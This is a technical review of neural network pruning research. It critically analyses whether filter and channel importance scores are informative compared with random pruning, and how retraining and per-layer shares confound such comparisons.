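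The CV doesn't have this problem. The absolute value of a Gaussian weight has mean $0.80\,\sigma$ and standard deviation $0.60\,\sigma$, so for the sum of $d$ of them

$$\mathrm{CV}(\ell_1) = \frac{0.60\,\sigma\sqrt{d}}{0.80\,\sigma d} \approx \frac{0.76}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The corresponding figure for the ℓ2 norm is $0.71/\sqrt{d}$. For 3×3 filters the two norms compare as follows:

| Input channels | Weights per filter | CV of ℓ2 norm | CV of ℓ1 norm |
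|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| 64 | 576 | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| 128 | 1,152 | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 256 | 2,304 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 512 | 4,608 | 1.0% | 1.1% |

So the ℓ1 norm is as flat as the ℓ2 norm. Its relative variance in the widest layer is 62 times larger, but almost entirely because the ℓ1 norms themselves are 54 times larger. The squares of both CVs appear in an appendix to Huang and colleagues' paper, as a step in the proof of a different result.

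The same objection applies to the other scores that they find flat. Taylor scores are often tiny, and a set of scores with a mean of 0.001 and a CV of 100% has a relative variance of only 0.001. That would look like zero on their plot even though the scores differ widely. It is therefore unclear whether the Taylor and batch-normalisation scores in VGG16 are flat.

Rescaling also gives a reason to doubt that norms measure importance. Where batch normalisation directly follows a convolution, it cancels the scale of each filter separately. Multiplying the filters by different numbers could therefore put their norms in any order without changing what the network computes. Norms may still be informative in practice, because training determines the filters' scales.

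Pooling the layers spreads the norms much more widely, but mostly by separating one layer from another. Huang and colleagues conclude that neither norm is prone to flatness in global pruning, but scores within a layer can still be nearly equal. Take two equally large groups of filters with the same $\sigma$, one with 576 weights per filter and one with 4,608. The pooled ℓ2 norms have a CV of about 48%, while the CVs within the groups are 3% and 1%. A global ranking would remove the whole group of smaller filters first and choose almost arbitrarily within it. Similarly, in ResNet-56, the filters of the first stage have much smaller norms than later ones, and global pruning starts with them.

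### Random removal with retraining

When filter norms are nearly equal, the filters may matter about equally, or they may differ in ways that the norm doesn't measure. To find out which, Huang and colleagues randomly removed 10% or 20% of the filters in every layer of VGG16 and the slightly deeper VGG19, both trained on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes), and then retrained the networks. They repeated each setting 20 times. Before pruning, VGG16 had an accuracy of 72.99% and VGG19 had 73.42%. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each setting.

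| Score named in the row | VGG16, 10% removed | VGG16, 20% removed | VGG19, 10% removed | VGG19, 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm | 71.41–72.65 | 71.01–72.47 | 71.99–73.15 | 71.11–73.02 |
| Taylor ℓ1 | 71.67–72.34 | 71.32–72.32 | 71.67–73.04 | 71.60–72.98 |
| Taylor ℓ2 | 71.87–72.37 | 71.66–72.27 | 72.12–72.99 | 72.04–72.83 |
| Batch-norm scale | 71.09–71.66 | 71.02–71.57 | 72.01–73.23 | 71.98–72.32 |
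| Batch-norm shift | 71.15–72.58 | 71.06–72.11 | 72.25–73.23 | 72.04–72.65 |

The best and worst runs differ by 0.34 to 1.91 points. Huang and colleagues argue that filters with such similar scores should have given similar results, and that the scores may therefore not represent importance.

I don't think the experiment can carry that conclusion.

Retraining is random, so accuracy would vary somewhat even if every run removed the same filters. Measuring that variation would require retraining one pruned network several times. No run used a score to choose filters, so the table also can't show whether ranking them would have worked better than choosing at random. Removing 20% of filters instead of 10% lowered VGG16's accuracy by only 0.2 points on average and VGG19's by almost nothing, which suggests that retraining had repaired most of the damage.

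It is also unclear why each row is named after a score, since a uniformly random choice doesn't depend on any score. With 20% of VGG16 removed, the row averages range from 71.12% to 71.87%. That spread is several times what chance would produce between 20-run averages of a single procedure, so something else must have differed between the rows. The Taylor ℓ2 average (71.65%) is also lower than the minimum of the runs it summarises.

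*Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) includes the comparison that is missing here. It pruned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 one layer at a time, removing the filters with the smallest ℓ1 norms, the filters with the largest, or random filters. Removing the smallest did better than removing random filters in most layers, and in every layer when 90% of the filters were removed. Accuracy dropped quickly when the largest were removed first. So norm rankings can tell filters apart, at least in a network where some layers have a wide enough range of norms or many filters with norms near zero.

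*Network Pruning via Feature Shift Minimization* (2022) reports a more mixed result, also on CIFAR-10. The ℓ1 norm and HRank, a score based on a filter's outputs, were effective for low-dimensional features but not substantially better than random pruning for high-dimensional ones. If the high-dimensional features are those of wide layers, the concentration of norms could explain this. Wide layers may also simply have so many spare filters that it hardly matters which ones are pruned.

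### What agreement between scores is worth

Huang and colleagues' other main finding is that several scores rank filters almost identically. They compared the ℓ1 norm, the ℓ2 norm and two versions of the geometric-median score, and found Spearman correlations above 0.9 in most convolutional layers. In the third convolutional layer of VGG16, the same eight filters ranked lowest under both norms. In the twelfth layer of ResNet-18, five of the lowest eight were the same.

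It would be a mistake to read this as several methods confirming one another. For a Gaussian weight $w$, the correlation between $|w|$ and $w^2$ is 0.94, and the same holds for sums over any number of independent weights. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of pure noise therefore have a Spearman correlation of about 0.93. A layer with random, untrained weights would show the same "strong agreement", although its filters have not learned anything. (This calculation is original as well.)

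Geometric-median pruning belongs to the same group for a related reason. If a layer's filters scatter evenly around zero, their geometric median is close to zero, so each filter's distance from it is nearly the same as its norm. The method was designed for layers where the norms barely differ, but when the filters are centered on zero, its scores barely differ either, and they rank the filters in nearly the same order as the norms.

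Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that the rankings converge as filters get larger. They divide each norm by its average and show that the ratio of the two normalized norms has a variance of at most about $(\pi-1)/(2d)$, which goes to zero as the filter size $d$ grows. The bound ignores the covariance between the norms, so it would also hold for two unrelated scores with the same CVs. Two independent scores that each vary by 1% have a ratio close to 1 for every filter, even though their rankings are unrelated. The proof therefore shows only that each norm varies little across filters relative to its average. Under the Gaussian assumption, the correlation between the norms stays at 0.94 however large the filters are.

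Scores that rank filters similarly can still lead to different accuracy losses. In one experiment with ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, accuracy straight after pruning was 53.4% for the ℓ2 norm, 50.6% for the ℓ1 norm and 45.1% for the geometric-median score. After retraining, all three networks were at about 70.2%.

Disagreement between scores is more informative, because two scores that contradict each other can't both be right. Huang and colleagues found many disagreements between different families of scores. In VGG16's second layer, a score that counts how often a filter's output is above zero ranked filter 5 as the least important, while both Taylor scores ranked it as the most important of the 64 filters. Removing that filter and measuring the loss would show which score was wrong about it.

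### The Selection Plateau preprint

Agreement can also be exact. *Selection Plateau and a Sparsity-Dependent Hierarchy of Pruning Features* contains a lemma about scores that depend only on a channel's magnitude rank within its layer. If two such scores both increase with the rank, and each layer loses a fixed number of channels, they remove the same channels. The proof is one line, since an increasing function preserves order. (The lemma is worded for monotone functions in general, but a decreasing one would reverse the order and remove the opposite end.)

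The lemma doesn't explain why magnitude, Taylor scores and Wanda often perform alike, because Taylor scores and Wanda use gradients or activations as well as weights. The preprint's introduction suggests that it does, but a later passage limits the lemma's scope accordingly.

The experiment used ViT-Small, a transformer for images, on CIFAR-10. Each score was a Taylor score multiplied by one or more features computed from the channel's rank, with exponents chosen by an automatic search on 1,024 images. Some features rose almost steadily with the rank, and others oscillated. The table shows percent accuracy for four of the scores, averaged over three seeds.

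| Channels removed | Taylor score alone | With a nearly monotone feature | With random monotone curves | With four oscillating features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.1 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 93.2 |
| 60% | 75.7 | 86.5 | 86.7 | 85.1 |
| 70% | 60.0 | 62.2 | 62.7 | 69.3 |
| 80% | 24.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 | 40.3 |

The two monotone variants stay within about half a point of each other, which is the plateau in the title. They match the lemma only approximately because the Taylor factor also affects the order, so the two scores may not remove exactly the same channels.

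At 70%, the oscillating features do about 7 points better, so better choices of channels existed than those on the plateau. Most of that gain comes from the search for exponents, since the same features with equal exponents gain only 0.5 points. The preprint attributes the gain to information independent of magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with computing the features from each channel's rank.

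The preprint's results come from one model, one data set and three seeds, and its claims are limited to that setting. The comparison also doesn't include pruning randomly chosen channels, so the results don't show whether the plateau is well above random pruning or close to it.

### How normalisation hides flatness

Before scoring, the preprint replaces each channel's magnitude with its rank within the layer, spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.0. In Huang and colleagues' two imaginary layers, the norms 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.01 become 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the norms 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92 become 0.1, 0.4, 1.0 and 0.7, with the tie broken arbitrarily. Both layers now have a CV of 61%, so it is impossible to tell from the normalised scores that one of them was flat. In a layer with 1,536 channels, as in ViT-Small, the CV after this step is always 47%.

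Rescaling by range has a similar effect. *Structured Channel Network Pruning with Bi-Sparse Matrix Factorization* (2026) rescales the scores in each layer so that the 5th percentile becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1. It makes an exception only if the two percentiles are less than $10^{-12}$ apart. This prevents division by zero, but a layer whose scores differ by 1% still ends up with the same range as one whose scores differ a hundredfold.

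Other methods try to widen the gaps with extra information. *WHC* (2023) identifies the small variance of norms as a weakness of norm-based pruning and weights each norm by how much the filters differ in direction. That could help where some filters are near-copies of others. It would do very little in a layer that fits the Gaussian assumption, because two random filters with 4,608 weights are almost perpendicular, so the weighting factor is about 0.99 for nearly every pair. Wider gaps alone also don't make a ranking more reliable. *Spectral Complex Autoencoder Pruning* (2026) still cites flat and near-identical scores as weaknesses of common pruning criteria.

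Normalising scores is useful when ranking channels across layers. In the ViT-Small experiment, ranking raw magnitudes across all layers and removing 70% of the channels left an accuracy of about 11%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Huang and colleagues likewise recommend some normalisation, or a minimum number of filters per layer, to stop global pruning from emptying the early layers of ResNets. But the CV has to be computed from each layer's raw scores, because after normalisation it reflects the normalisation method rather than the network.

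## Random channel pruning: how retraining hides differences between rankings

After retraining, a network pruned using an arbitrary ranking can be nearly as accurate as one pruned using an informative ranking. The main experiments on this used image classifiers designed in the 2010s, but the same problem affects any comparison of rankings made after retraining.

### Six scores against random choice

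Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, trained VGG-16 on ImageNet to 69% accuracy and then removed 25%, 50% or 75% of the filters in each layer. They pruned one layer at a time, working backwards from the last convolutional layer, and retrained the network for one epoch (one pass over the training images) after each. Finally, they retrained it for 12 epochs on only a tenth of the images. For the 50% setting, they also tried a final retraining on all the images. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

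| How filters were chosen | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 norm | 66.7 | 59.3 | 43.6 | 67.6 |
| Mean activation | 65.2 | 57.0 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| Random | 65.0 | 56.9 | 41.5 | 67.0 |
| Share of zero outputs | 64.7 | 56.4 | 42.2 | 67.1 |
| Entropy (variety of outputs) | 64.1 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 66.4 |
| Entropy × mean activation | 63.7 | 55.0 | 40.1 | 66.3 |
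| Gradient size | 63.6 | 54.3 | 37.9 | 66.6 |

Every method removes the same share of each layer, so random pruning is a matched control. It ranks third of seven in every column. Mittal and colleagues argue from this result that recovery during retraining matters more than the choice of filters.

The table supports a weaker conclusion. With half the filters removed, the gap between the best and worst method shrinks from 5.0 points to 1.3 when retraining uses all the images, and the norm's lead over random pruning shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.6. The norm still leads in all four columns and gradient size comes last in three, which would be odd if the differences were only noise, though someone who saw only the last column would probably call the scores interchangeable. The two 50% columns have a rank correlation of 0.71, which is only suggestive with seven methods.

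The norm's lead did not carry over to ResNet-50, where random pruning beat it in all six settings, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. For example, the intact network had an accuracy of 74.5%, and with half the filters removed from 16 layers, random pruning reached 68.3% and the norm 67.7%. Mittal and colleagues give one accuracy per setting and don't report how much it varies over repeated draws, so it's hard to tell whether such gaps are due to chance.

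The methods differed more when more filters were removed. In another experiment, Mittal and colleagues retrained and tested VGG-16 on only 52 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With 25% of the filters removed, accuracy was 86.7% for pruning by norm, 85.9% for random pruning and 84.9% for pruning by gradient size. With 75% removed, the figures were 72.9%, 69.2% and 63.4%. A tie after removing a small share of filters is therefore weak evidence about the ranking, because removing so few does little damage whichever ones are chosen.

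They also measured accuracy straight after pruning each layer. Random pruning did no more damage than pruning by the scores, except in the first four layers, where pruning by the norm did less. This is better evidence against the scores than the final accuracies are, but retraining still affects the measurements, because they had already pruned and retrained the later layers by the time they pruned an early one.

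### How the surviving channels compensate

Each channel computes a weighted sum of the channels in the layer below. If the survivors carry roughly the same information as a removed channel, new weights on the survivors can restore most of the sum. Some of this repair doesn't even need ordinary training. In 2022, Li, Adamczewski and colleagues, in *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression*, corrected each pruned layer by solving

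$$\min_X \; \lVert F_o - X F_p \rVert^2$$

where $F_o$ holds the surviving channels' outputs in the original network and $F_p$ their outputs in the pruned one. The solution $X$ is the mixture of surviving channels that best reproduces the original outputs, and it can be merged into the layer's weights at no extra cost.

Full retraining repairs a pruned network by adjusting many layers. In the extended version of their study, Mittal and colleagues retrained only parts of VGG-16 after pruning. Accuracy was 67% when they retrained all layers, 66.2% when they retrained only the convolutional layers, 57.9% when they retrained only the pruned layer and its two neighbours, and 8% when they retrained only the fully connected layers at the end.

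Retraining also removes traces of the selection. Pruning by norm left the eleventh layer with a lopsided distribution of filter norms, because it removed the lower half. After retraining, the distribution was close to a bell curve again. Mittal and colleagues suggest this means the norm may not be the best criterion, but retraining could reshape the norms in the same way after a good selection.

In the earlier example with 144 heads, pruning a quarter of them at random lost 3.60 points, while pruning by the ranking in the uneven case lost 0.50. If retraining recovers 90% of any loss, the remaining losses are 0.36 and 0.05 points. The gap falls from 3.10 points to 0.31, well below the standard error on 1,000 questions, so the two pruned networks would appear to perform equally well. The ranking's correlation with the true loss from removing each head is still 0.85, so a tie after retraining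 can't show that the scores were flat.

### Random search over layer widths

Li and colleagues use "random pruning" differently, to mean choosing at random how many channels to remove from each layer. An importance score then picks the channels within the layer. They wanted a neutral benchmark in which every score gets the same search procedure.

For each score, they sampled 100 sets of layer widths that kept the network's computation within two percentage points of a target, pruned the network to each set, and applied the least-squares correction above. They then retrained the five most accurate networks for 5 epochs, and the best of those for another 25 epochs on ImageNet or 50 on the CIFAR data sets. The six scores were the two norms, the geometric median, a Taylor score, the sensitivity of the next layer to a channel, and the change in the network's output probabilities when a channel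 is masked. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network and data | Computation kept | Intact | Best score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 70% | 73.4 | 73.2 (sensitivity) | 72.0 (geometric median) |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 70% | 69.8 | 68.3 (sensitivity) | 67.9 (ℓ1 norm) |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 50% | 69.8 | 65.5 (geometric median) | 64.7 (sensitivity) |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 70% | 76.2 | 75.7 (ℓ2 norm) | 75.2 (ℓ1 norm) |
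| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 70% | 71.9 | 68.2 (ℓ2 norm) | 67.8 (ℓ1 norm) |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 94.3 | 94.0 (geometric median) | 93.5 (Taylor) |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 94.4 | 93.6 (geometric median) | 92.9 (output change) |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-100 | 50% | 68.5 | 66.7 (geometric median and output change) | 65.8 (Taylor) |

Li and colleagues found that no score was clearly the best. Sensitivity was the best score on ResNet18 at 70% of the computation and the worst at 50%. The geometric median was best or tied for best in four of the eight settings but came last on VGG16. Its result on VGG16 may be due to network size rather than the score, because the random search had given it the fewest parameters of the six, 108 million compared with 131 million for the leader.

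Retraining length affected accuracy more than the choice of score did. A ResNet50 pruned to about half its computation reached 74.2% accuracy after 25 epochs of retraining and 75.1% after 120, while accuracy across the six scores on ResNet50 varied by only 0.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that long retraining substitutes for the benefits of more advanced scores, and they call for a standard number of retraining epochs.

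The benchmark shows that six scores do about equally well after retraining. This could happen if all six were informative or if none was. We can't tell which from these results, because none of them compares the scores with a random choice of channels.

### A case where random pruning did much worse

Lubana and Dick (2020) report large gaps on CIFAR-100 in *A Gradient Flow Framework for Analyzing Network Pruning*. They pruned networks early in training, either once after a single epoch or over 5 or 25 rounds with one epoch before each, and then completed a 160-epoch training schedule. The pruning target was 65% of the filters in VGG-13 and MobileNet-V1 and 50% in ResNet-56. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

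| Network | Rounds | Random, whole network | Random, equal share per layer | Weight norm | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 (69.6% intact) | 1 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| | 5 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| | 25 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| MobileNet-V1 (69.1%) | 1 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| | 5 | 6.6 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| | 25 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-56 (71.0%) | 1 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
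| | 5 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| | 25 | 27.5 | 70.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

The ResNet-56 results don't count against random pruning. With one round of pruning, both random methods did as well as the importance scores. With more rounds, their accuracy collapsed, which Lubana and Dick attribute to rounding the number of filters removed. Removing 50% over 25 rounds means removing about 2% per round, or a third of a filter in a layer of 16. This rounded down to zero, so those layers lost no filters, and the wider layers lost far too many to compensate. The network that lost 70.0 points of accuracy was guessing among 100 classes.

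The gaps on VGG-13 and MobileNet-V1 are much larger than the variation between seeds, which was below 0.3 points for the scores. Mittal and colleagues found small gaps between random pruning and most scores, even with 75% removed. The share removed therefore can't explain the contrast, and neither can short retraining, because VGG-13 and MobileNet-V1 had at least 135 epochs left after the last round. The number of rounds affects accuracy even without a ranking. On VGG-13, spreading random removal with equal shares over 25 rounds instead of one cut the accuracy loss from 5.6 to 3.2 points.

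How the pruning was divided among layers is a more likely explanation. Mittal and colleagues removed the same share of every layer under every method. In Lubana and Dick's experiment, the scores determined how much of each layer remained, and neither random method copied those shares. After one epoch, the filters have learned little and nearly all the training is still to come, so it should hardly matter which filters a layer keeps, while the number it keeps affects the network throughout training. Lubana and Dick cite evidence that giving a pruned network new random weights before retraining rarely changes its accuracy, and they infer that the important differences between scores are in the architectures they produce.

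This explanation is an inference, since the experiment has no matched random control. Some evidence also suggests that how removals are divided among layers matters less in trained networks. When Mittal and colleagues moved most of the removals in VGG-16 to its wide layers, keeping the total at half the filters, accuracy rose only from 67.0% to 67.6%. Shuffling which filters are removed within each layer, while keeping each layer's share of the removals the same, would separate the effect of that division from the effect of choosing particular filters.

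### Does immediate damage predict final accuracy?

Oracle pruning chooses the set of components whose removal raises the training loss least. If retraining reorders the results, this set might be the wrong choice, even with a perfect estimate of the immediate damage. To test this, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, trained about 37,000 models. They pruned networks in many ways, recorded the training loss straight after pruning, retrained, and compared that loss with the final test accuracy.

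They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $C$ counts the pairs of pruned networks that both lists put in the same order, $D$ counts the pairs in opposite orders, and $n$ is the number of networks. A low loss should go with a high accuracy, so a useful predictor has a clearly negative $\tau$. They required a value below −0.2 with a p-value under 5%.

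LeNet5-Mini, a toy network with ten filters per layer, is small enough to try every possible set of filters within a layer. On handwritten digits, immediate loss predicted final accuracy fairly well when few filters were removed. For the first layer, $\tau$ was −0.60 with 20% of the filters removed and −0.51 with 50%, but +0.24 with 80%. When half the filters in each of the three convolutional layers were removed at once, $\tau$ was −0.14.

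The larger networks showed no useful relationship. With half the filters removed from every layer, $\tau$ was 0.02 for ResNet56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet18 on ImageNet. It was 0.16 over ten pruned versions of the image transformer ViT-B/16. Feng and colleagues conclude that oracle pruning does not hold for modern networks that are retrained.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. On the larger networks, the researchers could only sample random sets, up to 1,000 per network, and treated the one with the lowest loss as the oracle's choice. For a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 draws lies about 3.2 standard deviations from the average. In the example with 144 heads, a perfect ranking beat the average random mask by 8.8 standard deviations. A set chosen by a good ranking can therefore lie far outside the sampled range, and differences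 among random sets may be too small to predict anything.

Another problem with the ViT-B/16 test is that pruning damaged all ten networks too badly for their losses to indicate which was damaged more. Immediately after pruning, the losses lay between 6.98 and 7.07, slightly worse than the $\ln 1000 = 6.91$ of a model that assigns equal probability to all 1,000 classes. Similar losses before retraining are informative only if the pruned networks still work. After retraining, the ten networks' accuracies ranged from 74.1% to 76.3%.

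Feng and colleagues also report how many random sets ended up better than the one the supposed oracle chose: 71% for VGG19, 37% for ResNet18 and 25% for ResNet56. They interpret 71% as worse than random pruning and the other two as somewhat better. But each percentage describes a single chosen set. If the loss carried no information, every percentage from 0 to 100 would be equally likely, so none of these values is surprising.

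Their most useful finding is that accuracy after a tenth of the usual retraining, with the learning-rate schedule shortened in proportion, correlated strongly with accuracy after the full run. That would be unlikely if the final differences were mostly noise from retraining. Some sets of filters therefore seem to be better starting points than others, even when the loss right after pruning doesn't show which ones.

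### Do the inherited weights matter at all?

If retraining can repair almost any selection, one might skip pruning and train a small network from scratch. Mittal and colleagues trained a VGG-16 this way with half the usual filters in every convolutional layer. It reached 61.9%, compared with 67.6% for the network pruned by norm and retrained. In a larger 2019 study of structured pruning in convolutional networks, Liu and colleagues found instead that training the pruned architecture from scratch matched or beat pruning.

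*Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) revisited the question for language models. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model with the Llama-3.1 architecture on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), removed about half of it by several methods, and retrained each pruned model on 50 billion more. For comparison, they trained each pruned architecture from scratch, once on the 50 billion retraining tokens and once on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight question sets.

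| Method and what it removes | Straight after pruning | After retraining | Scratch, 50 billion tokens | Scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth: layers | 41.5 | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Minitron-width: channels | 33.5 | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| FLAP: channels and heads | 48.6 | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Sheared LLaMA: channels, heads or layers | 63.3 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Wanda: two of every four weights | 56.0 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 66.2 |
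| Wanda: single weights | 64.3 | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |
| SparseGPT: two of every four weights | 60.9 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 67.1 |
| SparseGPT: single weights | 65.4 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 66.3 |

Inherited weights clearly help, by 3.7 to 8.8 points, when the scratch model trains only as long as the pruned model does after pruning. When the scratch model gets all 250 billion tokens, the results are mixed. Xu and colleagues conclude that fine-grained pruning keeps an advantage while structured pruning loses it. Their averages only loosely fit this pattern, because FLAP and Sheared LLaMA stay ahead of scratch training and one version of SparseGPT falls behind. Their error estimates for the individual tests imply a standard error of about 0.4 points for each average, and each setting had only one training run, so differences of around a point are uncertain.

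The advantage of inherited weights also fades with more retraining. Minitron-depth led a model trained from scratch on the same number of tokens by 10.9 points at 10 billion tokens, 3.7 at 50 billion and 0.8 at 500 billion. If a randomly initialized model can come that close, two models pruned differently from the same trained model may well become indistinguishable.

Retraining also brings the eight methods closer together. Their accuracies span 32 points straight after pruning and 3.7 points after retraining. Minitron-width starts with the worst perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), at 36,762 compared with 364 for Minitron-depth, but after retraining it is ahead, at 9.01 against 9.41. Xu and colleagues call perplexity straight after pruning a poor predictor of final quality, but across all eight methods its rank correlation with perplexity after retraining is 0.67,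 so it may still be somewhat informative.

These experiments show that a trained model is a good starting point, but they include no random pruning, so they don't show that it matters which half of the model the method keeps.

### Reporting accuracy before and after retraining

The recommendation of Mittal and colleagues to report results before and after retraining therefore needs two additions. The first measurement should come before retraining any layer, and both measurements need matched random controls with the same retraining budget. A third measurement after a short retraining is useful where pruning leaves the network close to guessing. The combinations have different meanings:

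| Straight after pruning | After retraining | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking beats random | Ranking beats random | The ranking is informative and the advantage lasts |
| Ranking beats random | Tie | The ranking is informative, but retraining repairs the difference |
| Tie, with accuracy well above guessing | Tie | There is no sign that the ranking is informative |
| Tie, with accuracy well above guessing | Ranking beats random | The score may predict recovery better than immediate damage |
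| Tie, with accuracy near guessing | Either | The first measurement is uninformative and needs repeating with fewer components removed |

A tie between a ranking and random pruning is stronger evidence against the ranking before retraining than after, provided the test can detect a difference of useful size. Even then, a tie doesn't prove that the channels matter equally, because a score that doesn't track importance would also tie with random pruning. Telling these cases apart requires removing channels one at a time and measuring the damage before any retraining.

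## Pruning before training: shuffling the choice within each layer

Lubana and Dick did not shuffle the choice of filters within each layer, so their results don't show whether that choice mattered. Researchers have used such shuffling mainly to test methods that prune a network before training it. Pruning that early would save computation during training as well as afterwards.

### How SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow score weights

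SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, published in 2019 and 2020, rank the individual weights of an untrained network. SNIP computes first-order Taylor scores on a small batch of images and removes the lowest-scoring weights.

GraSP tries to keep the gradient large, so that the pruned network learns quickly. Its score is

$$s_i = -w_i\,(Hg)_i$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. A high score means that the gradient would stay as large or grow without the weight, so GraSP removes the highest-scoring weights.

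SynFlow uses no data. It replaces every weight by its absolute value, feeds in an image made of ones and adds up the outputs to get a total $R$. The score is

$$s_i = |w_i|\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial |w_i|}$$

which measures how much of $R$ flows through the weight. SynFlow removes weights over 100 rounds and computes new scores in each.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods with plain random pruning and with magnitude pruning, which removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. The experiments used ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet (small images in 200 classes) and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with three to five seeds per setting.

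The scores generally beat plain random pruning. Random pruning could remove up to 20% of VGG-16's weights without reducing its accuracy, while SNIP and SynFlow could each remove up to 59%. For ResNet-18 the limits were 20% for random pruning, 79% for SynFlow and 89.3% for SNIP. ResNet-50 was harder to prune. Its accuracy fell from 76.2% to 73.9% when SNIP removed 60% of the weights, and to 65.7% at 90%. With GraSP, it fell to 73.4% and 67.0% at the same two levels.

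Frankle and colleagues then shuffled the positions of the removed weights within each layer and trained the networks as before. On all the convolutional networks, accuracy stayed the same or improved for every score. They conclude that the scores are useful for deciding how much to remove from each layer, but that the weights within a layer could be chosen at random. Shuffling lowered accuracy somewhat in LeNet-300-100, a small network without convolutions, but mainly at the highest sparsities (shares of weights removed), where accuracy was already collapsing.

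### Layer shares and the choice within layers

Plain random pruning takes about the same share from every layer. Comparing it with a global ranking therefore tests both the layer shares (how much each layer loses) and the choice of components within layers, while a matched random control tests only the choice. With $L$ for the loss in accuracy, the comparison splits into two parts:

$$L_{\text{plain}} - L_{\text{ranking}} = (L_{\text{plain}} - L_{\text{matched}}) + (L_{\text{matched}} - L_{\text{ranking}})$$

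The first bracket is the gain from the layer shares, and the second is the gain from the choice within layers.

In an invented example, a network has two layers of 100 filters each. As in the earlier model, the accuracy lost by removing several filters is the sum of their individual losses. These losses are spread evenly between 0.05 and 0.15 accuracy points in layer A, and between 0.01 and 0.03 in layer B. If we remove 80 of the 200 filters, plain random pruning takes about 40 from each layer and loses about 40 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.02 = 4.8 points.

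One ranking scores every filter in layer B below every filter in layer A, but orders the filters within each layer randomly. Another wrongly scores every filter in A below every filter in B, but orders the filters within each layer perfectly.

| Ranking | Removed from A and B | Loss by ranking | Matched random control | Plain random pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good layer shares, random within layers | 0 and 80 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
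| Bad layer shares, perfect within layers | 80 and 0 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 |

The ranking that orders filters randomly within layers beats plain random pruning by 3.2 points, entirely because it spares layer A. The ranking that orders them perfectly within layers does worse than plain random pruning, although it beats its matched control by 0.8 points. So comparing rankings with plain random pruning can make an arbitrary choice of filters look better than an excellent one.

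Rank correlations over the whole network can be misleading in the same way, as they were for VGG11-BN. In this example, the ranking that is random within layers still has an average Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the true costs.

A matched control can't test the choice of components within a layer that loses all of them or none, because there is only one way to do either. In the example, the comparison for the first ranking therefore tests only the choice within layer B.

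Shuffling could also give a pruned network an unfair advantage. Pruning sometimes leaves weights in place but cuts them off from the output, and shuffling can reconnect them, which makes the network effectively larger. Frankle and colleagues measured this effect, and it was small. At sparsities where magnitude pruning after training still preserves full accuracy, the shuffled networks had at most 0.26% more connected weights than the originals. At the highest sparsities, the difference reached 3.5%.

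### Why shuffling did no harm

The result is easiest to understand for magnitude pruning. Before training, the weights in a layer are random draws from a bell curve, so their order by size is due to chance. But the width of the curve depends on the layer. Under a common rule, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2/d}$ for filters with $d$ weights, which gives 0.059 for 3×3 filters with 64 input channels and 0.021 for those with 512. A cut-off of 0.02 would then remove about 27% of the weights in the 64-channel layer and 66% in the 512-channel layer.

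When Frankle and colleagues initialized every layer's weights with the same standard deviation, magnitude pruning did no better than plain random pruning. Its advantage had come entirely from the share of weights it pruned in each layer. The scores had low validity, but they were not flat, since the absolute values of Gaussian weights have a coefficient of variation of about 76% within a layer.

Shuffling sometimes improved SynFlow because its ranking, though not arbitrary, produced a pattern within layers that was worse than chance. When SynFlow removes some of a neuron's outgoing weights, fewer paths run through the incoming ones. Their scores fall, so SynFlow tends to remove them in later rounds, and eventually the whole neuron can disappear. In ResNet-18 with 96.5% of the weights removed, SynFlow had eliminated 69% of the neurons (here, convolutional channels), compared with 32% for SNIP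 and 14% for GraSP. Shuffling cut SynFlow's figure to 3.5%.

Frankle and colleagues also inverted the scores, removing the weights ranked most important. Accuracy fell for magnitude, SNIP and SynFlow, but inverting a global ranking also changes the share of weights removed from each layer, so the drop can't show that the choice within layers matters. GraSP did equally well with its scores inverted, which casts doubt on whether its score identifies weights that help the network learn.

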